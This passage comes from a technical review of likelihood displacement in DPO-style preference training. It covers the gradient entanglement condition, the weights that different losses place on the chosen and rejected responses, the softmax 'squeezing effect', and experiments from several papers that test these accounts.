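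The direction of the effect is as predicted, but Yuan and colleagues note that the chosen response fell in the suffix runs without a violation of the gradient condition. The inner product had grown, but not past the threshold at which a pair's own update lowers its chosen response. Something else must have contributed, and updates on other pairs are a likely candidate. Training sums the updates from many pairs, so the change in the chosen response of pair i is

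Δlog π(chosen_i) ≈ Σ_j C_j (g_c,i · g_c,j − g_c,i · g_r,j).

The condition covers only the term with j = i. In sentiment classification, "positive" is the chosen label for one review and the rejected label for another. Many of the other terms therefore push down the probability of the chosen response.

### The weights that a loss puts on the two gradients

DPO gives the two gradients equal weight, but other losses don't. For any loss that depends on the two log-probabilities, let d_w be the weight with which the update raises the chosen response and d_l the weight with which it lowers the rejected one. These are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two log-probabilities, with the sign reversed for the chosen one. The formulas become

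Δlog π(chosen) ≈ η (d_w ‖g_c‖² − d_l g_c·g_r)

Δlog π(rejected) ≈ η (d_w g_c·g_r − d_l ‖g_r‖²).

When the inner product is positive, the chosen response rises if d_w/d_l is above g_c·g_r / ‖g_c‖², and the rejected response falls if d_w/d_l is below ‖g_r‖² / g_c·g_r. With the squared norms of 4 and 9 and the inner product of 5, these thresholds are 1.25 and 1.8. DPO's ratio of 1 is below both, so both responses fall. At a ratio of 1.5, the chosen response rises by 1 and the rejected one falls by 1.5, in units of ηd_l. At a ratio of 2, the chosen response rises by 3 and the rejected one rises by 1. A higher ratio makes it easier to raise the chosen response but harder to lower the rejected one.

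Yuan and colleagues worked out the two weights for a range of losses. The ratios for some of them are:

| Loss | How it differs from DPO | d_w/d_l |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Pulls the gap toward a fixed target | 1 |
| R-DPO | Corrects for response length | 1 |
| SimPO | Divides each log-probability by response length, uses no reference model | Rejected length / chosen length |
| SLiC-HF | Stops widening the gap at a target, adds a reward for the chosen response | 1 + λ below the target |
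| CPO | Uses no reference model, adds a reward for the chosen response | 1 + λ / (βσ(−βs)) |

Here λ is the strength of the added reward, and s is the chosen log-probability minus the rejected one. IPO and R-DPO have the same ratio as DPO, so they should be as likely to lower both probabilities. SimPO's ratio is below 1 when the chosen response is the longer one. CPO's ratio can become very large: with β at 0.1 and λ at 1, it is 21 when the two responses are equally probable and about 85 when s reaches 20. A ratio this large should raise the probability of the chosen response in almost any pair, and that of the rejected one too if the two are similar.

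They compared such losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The ratio explains why losses with an added reward tend to raise the chosen response's probability, which is the main difference between the losses. The log-probabilities of both responses rose overall in one run with Mistral 7B and fell in one with Llama 3 8B. In each run, they also moved up and down together from one measurement to the next while the gap between them widened.

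These curves come from evaluation pairs that the models did not train on. They are therefore weaker evidence for the formula, which describes how an update on a pair affects that same pair, but they show that the coupling extends beyond the training pairs. Two summaries of the same post have much in common, so an update that makes the model less likely to write in their shared style will lower the probability of both.

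### Later tests of the condition

The most direct check is to take a single training step on a single pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports such a test, using two responses written by ChatGPT-4o. The step raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one, and barely affected unrelated responses. It also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, and the paper suggests that such spillover may lead to likelihood displacement. Similarly, a step that lowers the probability of one pair's rejected response could also lower that of a similar response that is the chosen one in another pair.

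Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, call the range between the two thresholds the disentanglement band. In terms of the cosine ρ, the band runs from ρ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖ to ‖g_r‖/(ρ‖g_c‖), so it narrows as the gradients become more closely aligned and closes when ρ reaches 1. To track the condition throughout training, they trained four models, from Pythia-410M to Qwen2.5-7B, for one epoch each and plotted d_w/d_l against the band.

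On Pythia-410M, the ratio for DPO and IPO repeatedly dipped below the band, and the probabilities of both responses fell. For CPO, the ratio often reached or exceeded the band's upper edge, and both probabilities rose. The pattern was stronger on Pythia-2.8B and milder on Qwen2.5-7B, where the chosen response's probability fell gradually under DPO. Chen and colleagues also tested losses that set the two weights independently, each based on its own response's log-probability. With one of these, DIL-BCE, the ratio mostly stayed inside the band, and the rejected response's probability fell without the chosen one's falling too. With another, DDRO, the ratio left the band on Pythia-2.8B, and the loss did not achieve this result. Setting the weights independently therefore doesn't guarantee that only the rejected response's probability falls, and the ratio's position relative to the band was the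 better predictor.

They also tested an intervention, reward calibration, which rescales the two weights during training so that d_w/d_l equals ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the worked example, this ratio is 1.5, at which the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls. Across losses and model sizes, calibration more often kept the chosen response stable while the rejected one fell. One exception was CPO on Mistral-7B, where both responses fell together for short stretches even though the calibrated ratio was mostly inside the band. Such exceptions don't contradict the mathematics, because the band describes one pair at one moment, but they show that the band cannot predict a whole run.

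Chen and colleagues' results for DPO seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who measured a consistently larger chosen gradient on Pythia-2.8B. If DPO falls below the band, the rejected gradient must be larger. Chen and colleagues used the same base model and trained mainly on the same dataset, UltraFeedback, but two differences in method could matter. They trained small adapters instead of the full model, and they estimated the gradients from the last adapter layers alone. On Mistral-7B, the band from this estimate closely matched the one computed from all trainable parameters. Wang and colleagues' averaging over pairs may also have favored the chosen gradient. Measuring the gradient norms and the change in each log-probability pair by pair would show which description is right.

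Another way to test the condition is to weaken the rejected term and see whether the chosen response recovers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* does this with a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks when the rejected response is already unlikely. On Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, ordinary DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by 11.90 and the rejected one by 26.35. With the factor computed from the whole response, the chosen log-probability rose by 1.17 and the rejected one fell by 7.31. The factor also makes the loss level off later, but this effect scales both changes at a given step and cannot reverse either one.

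The formula also implies that shrinking the rejected term can have the side effect of making the rejected response more likely. In the worked example, halving that term gives a ratio of 2, at which the probabilities of both responses rise. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports this effect for some runs with LLaMA-7B. There, the rejected log-probability fell by 0.88 under ordinary DPO but rose by 0.08 with a version of the factor based on the response's least likely tokens. After extended SFT, it rose by 2.17 with that version. The paper attributes these rises to the inner product, which is a reasonable inference from the formula, though the first rise is very small.

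In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem and applied the same condition in models that generate images by removing noise. DPO is supposed to reduce these models' error in reconstructing the chosen image and increase it for the rejected one, but in Stable Diffusion 1.5 both errors tended to rise. They capped the weight of the rejected gradient at ‖g_c‖² / (g_c·g_r), which is 0.8 in the worked example, and estimated this limit from gradients at the model's output. The error on the chosen image then dropped early in training and stayed low.

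It is less clear how much of this improvement is due to the condition itself. In the Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs with DPO, Fu and colleagues used only a tenth of the estimated limit as a safety margin, so the runs do not test whether the formula gives the correct limit. Reducing the rejected gradient by a constant factor also helped. On PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference, DPO scored 0.2131, a constant weight 0.2158 and the adaptive weight 0.2174. The constant weight therefore achieved more than half of the improvement without adapting to each pair's gradients. Fu and colleagues add that their safeguard becomes less reliable where the loss curves sharply, because the first-order expansion then predicts the effect of a step poorly.

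## The squeezing effect: what a negative gradient does to a softmax

The gradient condition predicts when an update lowers the chosen response's probability, but it doesn't identify which responses gain probability. The softmax partly explains this, because any probability that one token loses must go to other tokens. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) found that a negative gradient on an unlikely token raises the probability of the token that was already most likely, often while lowering the probability of nearly all the others. They named this the squeezing effect and proposed that it causes chosen responses to lose probability in off-policy DPO.

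### Three factors in one update

Ren and Sutherland began with a general question: after one training step on one example, how does the model's prediction on another example change? For predictions of a single token, the first-order answer is a product of three factors:

Δlog π(· | x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u).

Here x_u is the text that the model trains on and x_o is the text on which we observe the change. The left side is a list of changes in log-probability, one for each token in the vocabulary. The factors act from right to left:

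- **G, the residual,** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training text. For SFT on token y it is p − e_y, the gap between the model's prediction and the target. It sets the direction and strength of the push. DPO has one residual for each response, with opposite signs, and scales both by βσ(−m).
- **K, the empirical neural tangent kernel,** multiplies the parameter gradients of the logits on the two texts. It determines how much of the push on x_u carries over to x_o, so it works as the model's own measure of how similar the texts are.
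- **A** depends only on the current prediction for x_o. It turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting their average, weighted by probability. A token whose logit rises by less than this average becomes less likely.

Ren and Sutherland illustrated the role of K with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" for other images of a 4 and for images of a 9, which look similar, but hardly changed the predictions for dissimilar digits. In a language model, the input is the prompt plus the response so far, and the effects of all tokens in the training response add up.

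The formula holds for a single step if the step is small and the gradients are bounded. Adding up many steps requires a further assumption, because K changes as the network trains. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable, so that training on an image of a 4 keeps affecting predictions for 9s more than for 0s. This is weaker than the common theoretical assumption that K stays constant.

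In the digit classifier, the size of K changed a lot during training, but the ranking of digits by influence mostly held after an unsettled start. The evidence for language models is weaker. Computing K for one required too much computation, so a lower bound on its size was tracked instead. The bound was relatively stable, but K can change even when a lower bound on it does not.

### A negative gradient on one token

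To study the softmax alone, Ren and Sutherland froze the hidden embedding h and trained only the unembeddings. The kernel of a text with itself is then just ‖h‖² times the identity matrix, and the stability assumption is unnecessary. Write s for the learning rate times ‖h‖². A negative gradient on token y changes the logits by

Δz_i = +s p_i for every other token i,

Δz_y = −s (1 − p_y).

The most likely tokens therefore get the largest increases. Ren (2025) explains this intuitively in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. An update can make a token less likely by lowering its logit or by raising other logits, which enlarges the softmax denominator. If the token's logit is −10 and the highest logit is 10, raising the highest one enlarges the denominator most, because the exponential function is steepest there.

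Suppose the next word after "I'd like a cup of" is "tea" with probability 0.70, "coffee" with 0.20, "water" with 0.09 and "ink" with 0.01. The table shows the result of one negative gradient with s = 1, both for this case and for one in which all four words start out equally likely.

| Case | tea | coffee | water | ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
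| After a negative gradient on "ink" | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| After a negative gradient on "tea" | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Equal starting probabilities | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After a negative gradient on "ink" | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.109 |

The negative gradient on "ink" also makes "coffee" and "water" less likely, even though it raises their logits, because those logits rise by only 0.20 and 0.09, less than the weighted average change of 0.53. The average is that high because "tea" has most of the weight and its logit rises by 0.70. "Tea" gains 0.103 in probability, of which only 0.008 comes from "ink". The rest comes from "coffee" and "water", which the update did not target.

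When the negative gradient hits "tea" instead, all three other words gain. With equal starting probabilities, the other words gain equally.

Ren and Sutherland found the same three patterns in a simulation with 50 classes. When the distribution was nearly flat, pushing down one class spread its lost probability evenly over the others. They then used a distribution in which classes 5 to 11 held most of the probability. Pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved its probability to three other likely classes and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 10^−5, raised class 11 sharply and lowered every other class, including the three that had gained before.

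### Guarantees and tendencies

Two parts of the effect hold for any starting distribution and any step size. The targeted token loses probability, and the most likely of the other tokens gains it. This is because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so only the differences between the logit changes matter. The targeted token's logit is the only one that falls, and the logit of the most likely other token rises the most.

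Ren and Sutherland also list as a guarantee that the lost probability goes largely to this top remaining token, but their proof shows only that the token gains. If the distribution were uniform over 50 tokens, it would gain only 1/49 of what the targeted token loses. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) formally defines the effect only as a loss for the targeted token and a gain for the top remaining one. It also gives a three-class example in which only the most likely class gains.

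What happens to the remaining tokens depends on the distribution. For a small step, expanding the softmax to first order shows that a token i other than y gains probability if

p_i > Σ_j p_j² − p_y.

The sum of squares measures how peaked the distribution is. It equals 1 when one token has all the probability and 1/V when V tokens share it equally. When the negative gradient is applied to "ink", the threshold is 0.538 − 0.01, or about 0.53, and only "tea" is above it. When it is applied to "tea", the threshold is below zero, so every other word gains.

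This rule accounts for two tendencies that Ren and Sutherland describe. The threshold rises when the distribution is more peaked and when the targeted token is less probable. More than one token can still gain. If "tea" and "coffee" each had probability 0.45, "water" 0.09 and "ink" 0.01, a negative gradient on "ink" would make both "tea" and "coffee" more likely.

A larger step also raises the threshold. With s = 10 instead of 1, a negative gradient on "tea" changes the four probabilities to 0.020, 0.847, 0.127 and 0.006, so "ink" loses probability instead of gaining it. Since s is proportional to the squared norm of the hidden embedding, doubling that norm has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate.

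Real steps are much smaller than those in the table. In DPO, s also contains the factor βσ(−m), which is 0.05 at the start of training if β is 0.1. At a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7, which Ren and Sutherland used for some of their language models, s would reach 1 only if ‖h‖² were 40 million. Even with Adam's larger steps, the effect has to build up over many updates.

Over repeated updates, a token that starts out likely does not stay likely. The table continues the negative gradient on "tea" for four steps with s = 1:

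| Steps | tea | coffee | water | ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.409 | 0.140 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.593 | 0.154 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.778 | 0.131 | 0.009 |

For the first two steps, all the other words gain probability. By the fourth step, "tea" has become unlikely and only "coffee" gains. On-policy rejected responses should therefore cause less squeezing at first, because they start out fairly likely under the model, but continued training can remove this advantage. Ren makes a similar point about the later stages of DPO, when rejected responses have become very unlikely. The weight σ(−m) counteracts this late squeezing as it shrinks.

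### Lowering a probability or its logarithm

DPO pushes hard on very unlikely tokens because it lowers their log-probability. If it lowered the probability itself, the gradient would be multiplied by p_y, so the other logits would change by s p_y p_i. In the example, this smaller negative gradient on "ink" would leave "tea" at 0.701, "coffee" at 0.199 and "water" at 0.090.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this version for reinforcement learning, where the negative gradient comes from wrong answers. The logits of the most likely tokens still rise the most, and the paper argues that this narrows the range of reasoning paths the model explores.

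*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same proportionality for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of sampled answers against one another. But GRPO's objective divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it. Right after sampling, the two are equal, so the factor p_y cancels and the update is the same as for a log-probability. The ratio weakens the push only once the token has become less likely than it was at sampling. Unlikely tokens are therefore less protected than the formula alone implies.

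### Why the effect cancels when both responses share a context

The derivation so far covers a negative gradient alone, whereas DPO always combines it with a push toward the chosen response. When the chosen token c and the rejected token r follow exactly the same text, the two copies of p cancel, as shown earlier, and the logits change only in the direction e_c − e_r. Since p is what caused the squeezing, the squeezing disappears too. The table takes "coffee" as the chosen word and "ink" as the rejected one, again with s = 1:

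| Update | tea | coffee | water | ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative gradient on "ink" alone | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| DPO update, "coffee" over "ink" | 0.523 | 0.407 | 0.067 | 0.003 |

With the full DPO update, the probability of the chosen word doubles and the most likely word loses probability, the opposite of squeezing.

Razin and colleagues raised this as an objection and concluded that squeezing does not fully explain likelihood displacement. Like Yuan and colleagues, they proved that the chosen response never loses probability when responses are one token long and the hidden embedding is frozen, which is the setting Ren and Sutherland analyzed. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation in an appendix but maintain that squeezing dominates when the texts before the two tokens are dissimilar.

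The cancellation also depends on DPO giving both responses equal weight. With the weights d_w and d_l from the general formula, the logits change in proportion to

d_w e_c − d_l e_r + (d_l − d_w) p.

If the rejected response has the larger weight, as in SimPO when the chosen response is longer, part of the squeezing remains even when the context is the same. If the chosen response has the larger weight, as in CPO, the last term changes sign and takes probability away from the most likely tokens.

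### After the texts diverge

In most pairs, the chosen and rejected responses soon stop sharing a context. In Ren's example, the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe". Both "think" and "don't" follow the same context, so squeezing can begin only at the next word. Let p and q again be the predictions after the chosen and rejected text. The negative gradient at that word contributes q − e_r, which the chosen term e_c − p no longer offsets exactly.

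The kernel K then determines how much of the squeezing after the rejected text carries over to the chosen text. Suppose that half of it does. Let the next chosen word be "tea" and the next rejected word "ink", with these predictions and logit changes for s = 1:

| | tea | coffee | ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the rejected text | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Probability after the chosen text | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
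| Logit change from the chosen term | +0.100 | −0.090 | −0.010 |
| Logit change carried over from the rejected term | +0.045 | +0.450 | −0.495 |
| New probability after the chosen text | 0.885 | 0.110 | 0.005 |

The probability of "tea", the chosen token, falls to 0.885, whereas it would have risen to 0.915 without the effect of the rejected context. The negative gradient on "ink" mainly raises "coffee", the most likely word after the rejected text, and part of this squeezing carries over to the chosen context, where it lowers "tea".

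The gradient entanglement condition also predicts that the chosen token, "tea", will lose probability. In units of ‖h‖², the inner product of the two gradients is 0.031, which is larger than the chosen gradient's squared norm of 0.018. The squeezing calculation describes the same event in this example, and it also shows why "coffee" gains.

The two terms are so unequal here because unlikely tokens have larger gradients, and "ink" is far less likely than "tea". SFT on the chosen responses tends to create this kind of gap in probability, because it makes chosen tokens likely without directly training the model on the rejected ones.

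Ren extends the argument from one pair to a whole dataset. In his account, three forces act on a chosen response:

- its own term in the update, which pushes it up strongly,
- the rejected response to the same prompt, which pushes it down, though less strongly because K weakens the effect,
- the rejected responses to all other prompts, which each have a weak effect but act together.

He argues that updates on other chosen responses stay local and have little effect, while negative gradients keep raising the same likely tokens, so their effects add up. This can only be part of the explanation, because every chosen term also contains −p, which pushes likely tokens down. The negative gradients outweigh this only if the two effects are unbalanced, for instance because the chosen tokens are already likely and the rejected ones are not.

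Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs when chosen and rejected sequences are trained together, using a small model with a 16-token vocabulary that predicts each token from the one before it. The hidden embeddings were random and frozen, and the sequences were made of random tokens. Training on the chosen sequences alone made the predictions flatter. Training on both, with equal weight, made them noticeably more peaked, although the favored token could change during training. The cancellation is therefore incomplete when tokens follow different contexts, even when the hidden embeddings are frozen. But a more peaked distribution does not by itself mean the chosen sequences became less likely.

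### Squeezing and likelihood displacement

Some papers use "squeezing" for the fall in the chosen response's probability itself. *Gradient-Gated DPO*, for example, describes the fall in the chosen log-probability under ordinary DPO as severe squeezing. It treats three effects as forms of one problem: the chosen and rejected responses becoming less likely together, probability concentrating on likely outputs, and already unlikely responses collapsing. Likelihood displacement and squeezing often occur together, but likelihood displacement is a change in the average log-probability of chosen responses over a training run, whereas squeezing is a way that probability moves within a softmax.

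Squeezing can occur without displacement, as in reinforcement learning on wrong answers, where there may be no chosen response. In preference training, squeezing raises the probability of a chosen response's next token wherever the model already ranks that token first. If "tea" had been the next word of a chosen response, the negative gradient on "ink" would have raised the probability of "tea" from 0.70 to 0.80. After SFT on chosen responses, the model may rank many of their tokens first, so the net effect on a whole response depends on how many of its tokens are ranked first.

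Displacement can also occur without squeezing. In the earlier example, where both responses share a later token, the chosen response lost probability at its most likely token, so the distribution became flatter rather than more peaked. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with one-token responses to a single prompt, where the squeezing terms cancel exactly. They trace those cases to the unembeddings and to changes in the hidden embedding, which Ren and Sutherland's derivation holds fixed.

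A falling chosen log-probability is therefore not enough to establish squeezing. Researchers also need to check whether the most likely token at each position gains probability while the alternatives lose it, as Ren and Sutherland did in their language model experiments. The most likely tokens could still be gaining for another reason, so a stronger test is to make the rejected responses more likely before DPO and see whether probability then concentrates less on those tokens.

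## Tests of the squeezing effect in language models

To test their account, Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of text during training, most of which the model never trained on. They used four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Each model trained on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. At regular intervals, they measured the log-probabilities of 14 types of response to 500 of the training prompts:

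| Group | Responses tracked |
|---|---|
| Answers to the prompt | The chosen response, the rejected response, three rephrasings of each, and the model's own answer before finetuning |
| Unrelated English | The chosen responses to another training prompt and to a test prompt, and a random sentence |
| Scrambled text | The words of the chosen response in random order, and those of a random sentence in random order |

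### What the rephrasings separate

DPO trains directly on only two responses per pair, the chosen and the rejected. Rephrasings of the chosen response never appear in training, so their probabilities change only through spillover from training on other responses. If the chosen response loses probability more slowly than its rephrasings, the difference reflects the direct effect of training on it. If rephrasings of the chosen response lose probability more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one, the difference reflects spillover from the response each resembles. A decline shared by all these responses needs a further explanation.

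The rephrasings don't fully separate meaning from form. ChatGPT wrote two of the three, one meant to keep the meaning and change the wording, the other meant to keep the format and change the meaning. In the published example, both kept the meaning. Ren and Sutherland also found that SFT on one ChatGPT text made other ChatGPT texts more likely regardless of meaning, so training on one rephrasing also affects another through their shared style.

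In one baseline run, SFT raised the chosen response's log-probability from about −130 to −90. The log-probabilities of the rejected response, the rephrasings and the random sentence rose slightly and then fell. Ren and Sutherland explain that training on the chosen response initially makes similar texts more likely too. As the model fits the chosen response, its updates shrink and this effect fades, while the chosen response's rising probability continues to lower the probability of everything else. The log-probability of scrambled text fell from the start because scrambled text is too unlike the chosen response for training to make it more likely.

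### Every tracked response loses probability

Under DPO, the differences between responses matched these expectations. The chosen response lost probability more slowly than its rephrasings, and the rejected response lost it faster than its rephrasings. Rephrasings of the chosen response also lost probability more slowly than those of the rejected one. But all the tracked responses became less likely over the run, including unrelated sentences and scrambled text.

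In their model-by-model results, Ren and Sutherland report that the probability of the chosen response sometimes rose before it fell. Whether a run counts as showing likelihood displacement can therefore depend on when training stops.

They argue that spillover from the rejected response cannot account for such a broad decline. Spillover weakens as texts become less similar, yet the probabilities of almost all the texts fell, and much faster than during SFT at a similar learning rate. This is a plausibility argument, since they did not calculate how much spillover to expect. The drop in the scrambled text's probability adds little support, because SFT also lowers the probability of scrambled text.

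### The top token at each position

To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the prompt and the chosen response up to each position and took the log-probability of the most likely next token. They then added these values over the whole response. During eight epochs of DPO, the sum rose from −113 to −63. This gain of 50 exceeds the gain of about 40 that SFT produced for the chosen response. For a response of 100 tokens, the typical top token's probability would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

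The tokens in this sum do not form a response that the model would write. Suppose the chosen response is "You could try baking soda". The model's most likely first word might be "I". Its most likely next word might be "can" after "You", "use" after "You could", "a" after "You could try", and "soda" after "You could try baking". The measurement adds the log-probabilities of these five words. A model writing its own answer would begin with "I", and its next word would then depend on "I" rather than "You".

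The rise therefore shows that the model's predictions became more peaked along the chosen text, but it does not identify a full response that gained probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest that more peaked predictions make a model more likely to repeat phrases, and some answers from the models they trained did degenerate into repetition.

The sum also does not establish that the tokens that were most probable before training gained probability. Ren and Sutherland picked the top token afresh at each measurement, so it could change during training, and the sum rises whenever predictions sharpen. SFT raised it too, though more slowly. Where the chosen token is also the most probable one, the chosen term in the DPO update contributes to the rise as well. But the chosen response's log-probability fell while the sum rose, and the gap between the two can widen only at positions where a different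 token is most probable. At those positions, probability concentrated on tokens other than the chosen one, as the squeezing account predicts.

### Longer SFT makes the fall faster

In another experiment, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT for 0, 1 or 10 epochs before DPO, with the same learning rate in both stages. The longer the SFT, the faster the tracked responses lost probability once DPO began. They argue that long SFT strengthens squeezing by making predictions more peaked and eventually making rejected responses less likely.

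The experiment supports the squeezing account but does not distinguish it from other accounts that predict the same trend. Longer SFT makes the difference in size between the rejected and chosen gradients larger, so the gradient entanglement condition also predicts a faster fall. A model that closely fits the chosen responses also has more probability to lose on them, in line with the argument from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues about reference models.

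### SFT on both responses

Ren and Sutherland also tried to weaken squeezing by making the rejected responses more likely before DPO. They ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, then ran ordinary DPO. They justified training on the rejected responses by arguing that many of them are still reasonable and that DPO would make them less likely again.

In a test on Qwen1.5-1.8B with Anthropic-HH, SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses raised the probability of the chosen response about as much as the usual SFT did, and that of the rejected response far more. During DPO, the probabilities of the tracked responses then fell more slowly than in the usual pipeline. The top-token sum dropped at the start of DPO and ended lower. On UltraFeedback, it rose slowly at first instead of dropping.

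The initial drop is the most specific evidence for squeezing in these experiments. After SFT on both responses, many rejected tokens are among the model's most likely tokens, and a negative gradient on a likely token flattens the distribution instead of sharpening it.

To see whether this also improved the answers, Ren and Sutherland generated responses to 1,000 test prompts and had two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, compare them in pairs. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model that had SFT on both responses over the one from the usual pipeline:

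| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Before DPO, the model that had also trained on rejected responses was slightly worse, as expected. After four epochs of DPO, both judges preferred it, though they disagreed about the size of the advantage. With about 1,000 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 0.016, so the win rate of 0.52 from Claude's judgments after two epochs is consistent with a tie. The standard error does not include variation between training runs.

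Ren and Sutherland left degenerate answers out of the comparison. Both pipelines produced some, but the one with SFT on both responses produced fewer. If squeezing causes the repetition in these answers, leaving them out probably understates the benefit of reducing squeezing.

The intervention changes more than the strength of squeezing:

- It doubles the number of texts in SFT, and so the number of updates per epoch.
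- It changes the reference model.
- It shrinks the gradients of the rejected tokens, so the gradient entanglement condition also predicts a smaller fall in the chosen response.

The better answers are therefore evidence that very unlikely rejected responses make DPO work worse, but they are weaker evidence that squeezing is the mechanism. A useful control would be to run SFT on the chosen responses plus an equal number of other answers to the same prompts. This would show whether the benefit comes from the rejected responses themselves or from training on more varied text.

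### A repeat by another group

*Gradient-Gated DPO* repeated the measurement and the intervention on Pythia-410M, with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and the same learning rate. Under the usual pipeline, the log-probability of the top tokens rose by 5.85, while those of the chosen, rejected and unrelated responses fell. These changes match the direction of Ren and Sutherland's result, but the rise is far smaller than the 50 they reported. Differences in model and training length may explain part of the gap.

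The table compares how log-probabilities change during DPO after each kind of SFT. The value for the rejected response in the last column is calculated from the reported change in the gap between the two responses.

| Response | Usual SFT | SFT on both responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −11.90 | −12.20 |
| Rejected | −26.35 | −21.06 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 | −20.27 |

SFT on both responses reduced the loss on unrelated responses by about a quarter but did not reduce the fall of the chosen response. Ren and Sutherland's own curves show a slower fall for the chosen response as well, so the two groups disagree on the result that matters most for likelihood displacement. If squeezing were the main reason the chosen response falls, weakening it should have slowed that fall. The repeat suggests that squeezing explains more of the damage to other responses than of the damage to the chosen one,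 although a single small model is weak evidence.

### "Easy negatives" in vision-language models

Ren and Sutherland's experiments used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Ren acknowledges in his thesis that the evidence comes from small models and medium-sized datasets. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, applied the idea to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text. They attribute unstable preference training to "easy negatives", rejected responses that already have very low probability under the model. In their account, such a response contributes almost nothing to the loss but can still have a large gradient that squeezes probability toward the model's most likely output.

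The DPO formula only partly supports this, because the weight σ(−m) on both gradients shrinks along with the loss. When σ(m) is 0.99, the loss and the weight are both about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues describe a vulnerable region where σ(m) is between 0.8 and 0.99, but the weight in that region has already fallen to between 40% and 2% of its starting value. The greater danger comes from rejected responses that were unlikely from the start. The reference model also assigns them low probability, so the margin is still near zero and the weight near 0.5.

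Their method, cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO), has an SFT stage and a preference stage. The SFT stage trains on correct image captions and adds a penalty term for incorrect ones. In the preference stage, the loss multiplies the rejected response's log-probability gain over the reference model by a weight

w = σ((ℓ − ℓ_floor) / τ),

where ℓ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token. By default, ℓ_floor is −3 and τ is 1. A rejected caption with ℓ = −1 then gets a weight of 0.88, while one with ℓ = −6 gets only 0.05.

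To measure squeezing, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 10,000 simple image captions and examined their predictions on 1,000 others. Ordinary DPO often gave the top token more than 80% of the probability, while CW-DPO kept it at around 50–60%. The calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 under DPO but stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 under CW-DPO. These results fit the squeezing account, but CW-DPO also pushes down rejected captions less strongly, which should make the model change less in every respect. The total variation distance between predictions before and after training, which runs from 0 to 1, was indeed smaller for CW-DPO, at about 0.15 compared with 0.45 for DPO.

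They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The scores are for CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches human-written ones, on the COCO dataset:

| Training | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO | 137.2 |
| Full CW-DPO | 142.6 |
| Without the SFT stage | 137.6 |
| Without the preference stage | 140.7 |
| With a constant weight w | 141.5 |
| Without filtering out extremely easy negatives | 137.4 |

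The last row is the best evidence against easy negatives. Including them lowered performance by 5.2 points and left the model worse than if it had skipped preference training. The adaptive weight matters much less. Replacing it with a constant, such as 0.7 or 1.0, lowered performance by only 1.1 points, and at 1.0 the preference loss is the same as DPO's. The 2025 abstract nevertheless calls the weight the main source of the improvement. The abstract of the conference version, *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, does not include this claim.

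Most of the improvement seems to come from the SFT stage, whose purpose is unclear. Zhang and colleagues write that it keeps incorrect captions from becoming too unlikely, which would resemble SFT on both responses. But their formula penalizes the model only when incorrect captions are too likely, so it pushes their probability down. This stage still left predictions less peaked than ordinary SFT did, which is compatible with the squeezing account if the incorrect captions were likely to begin with.

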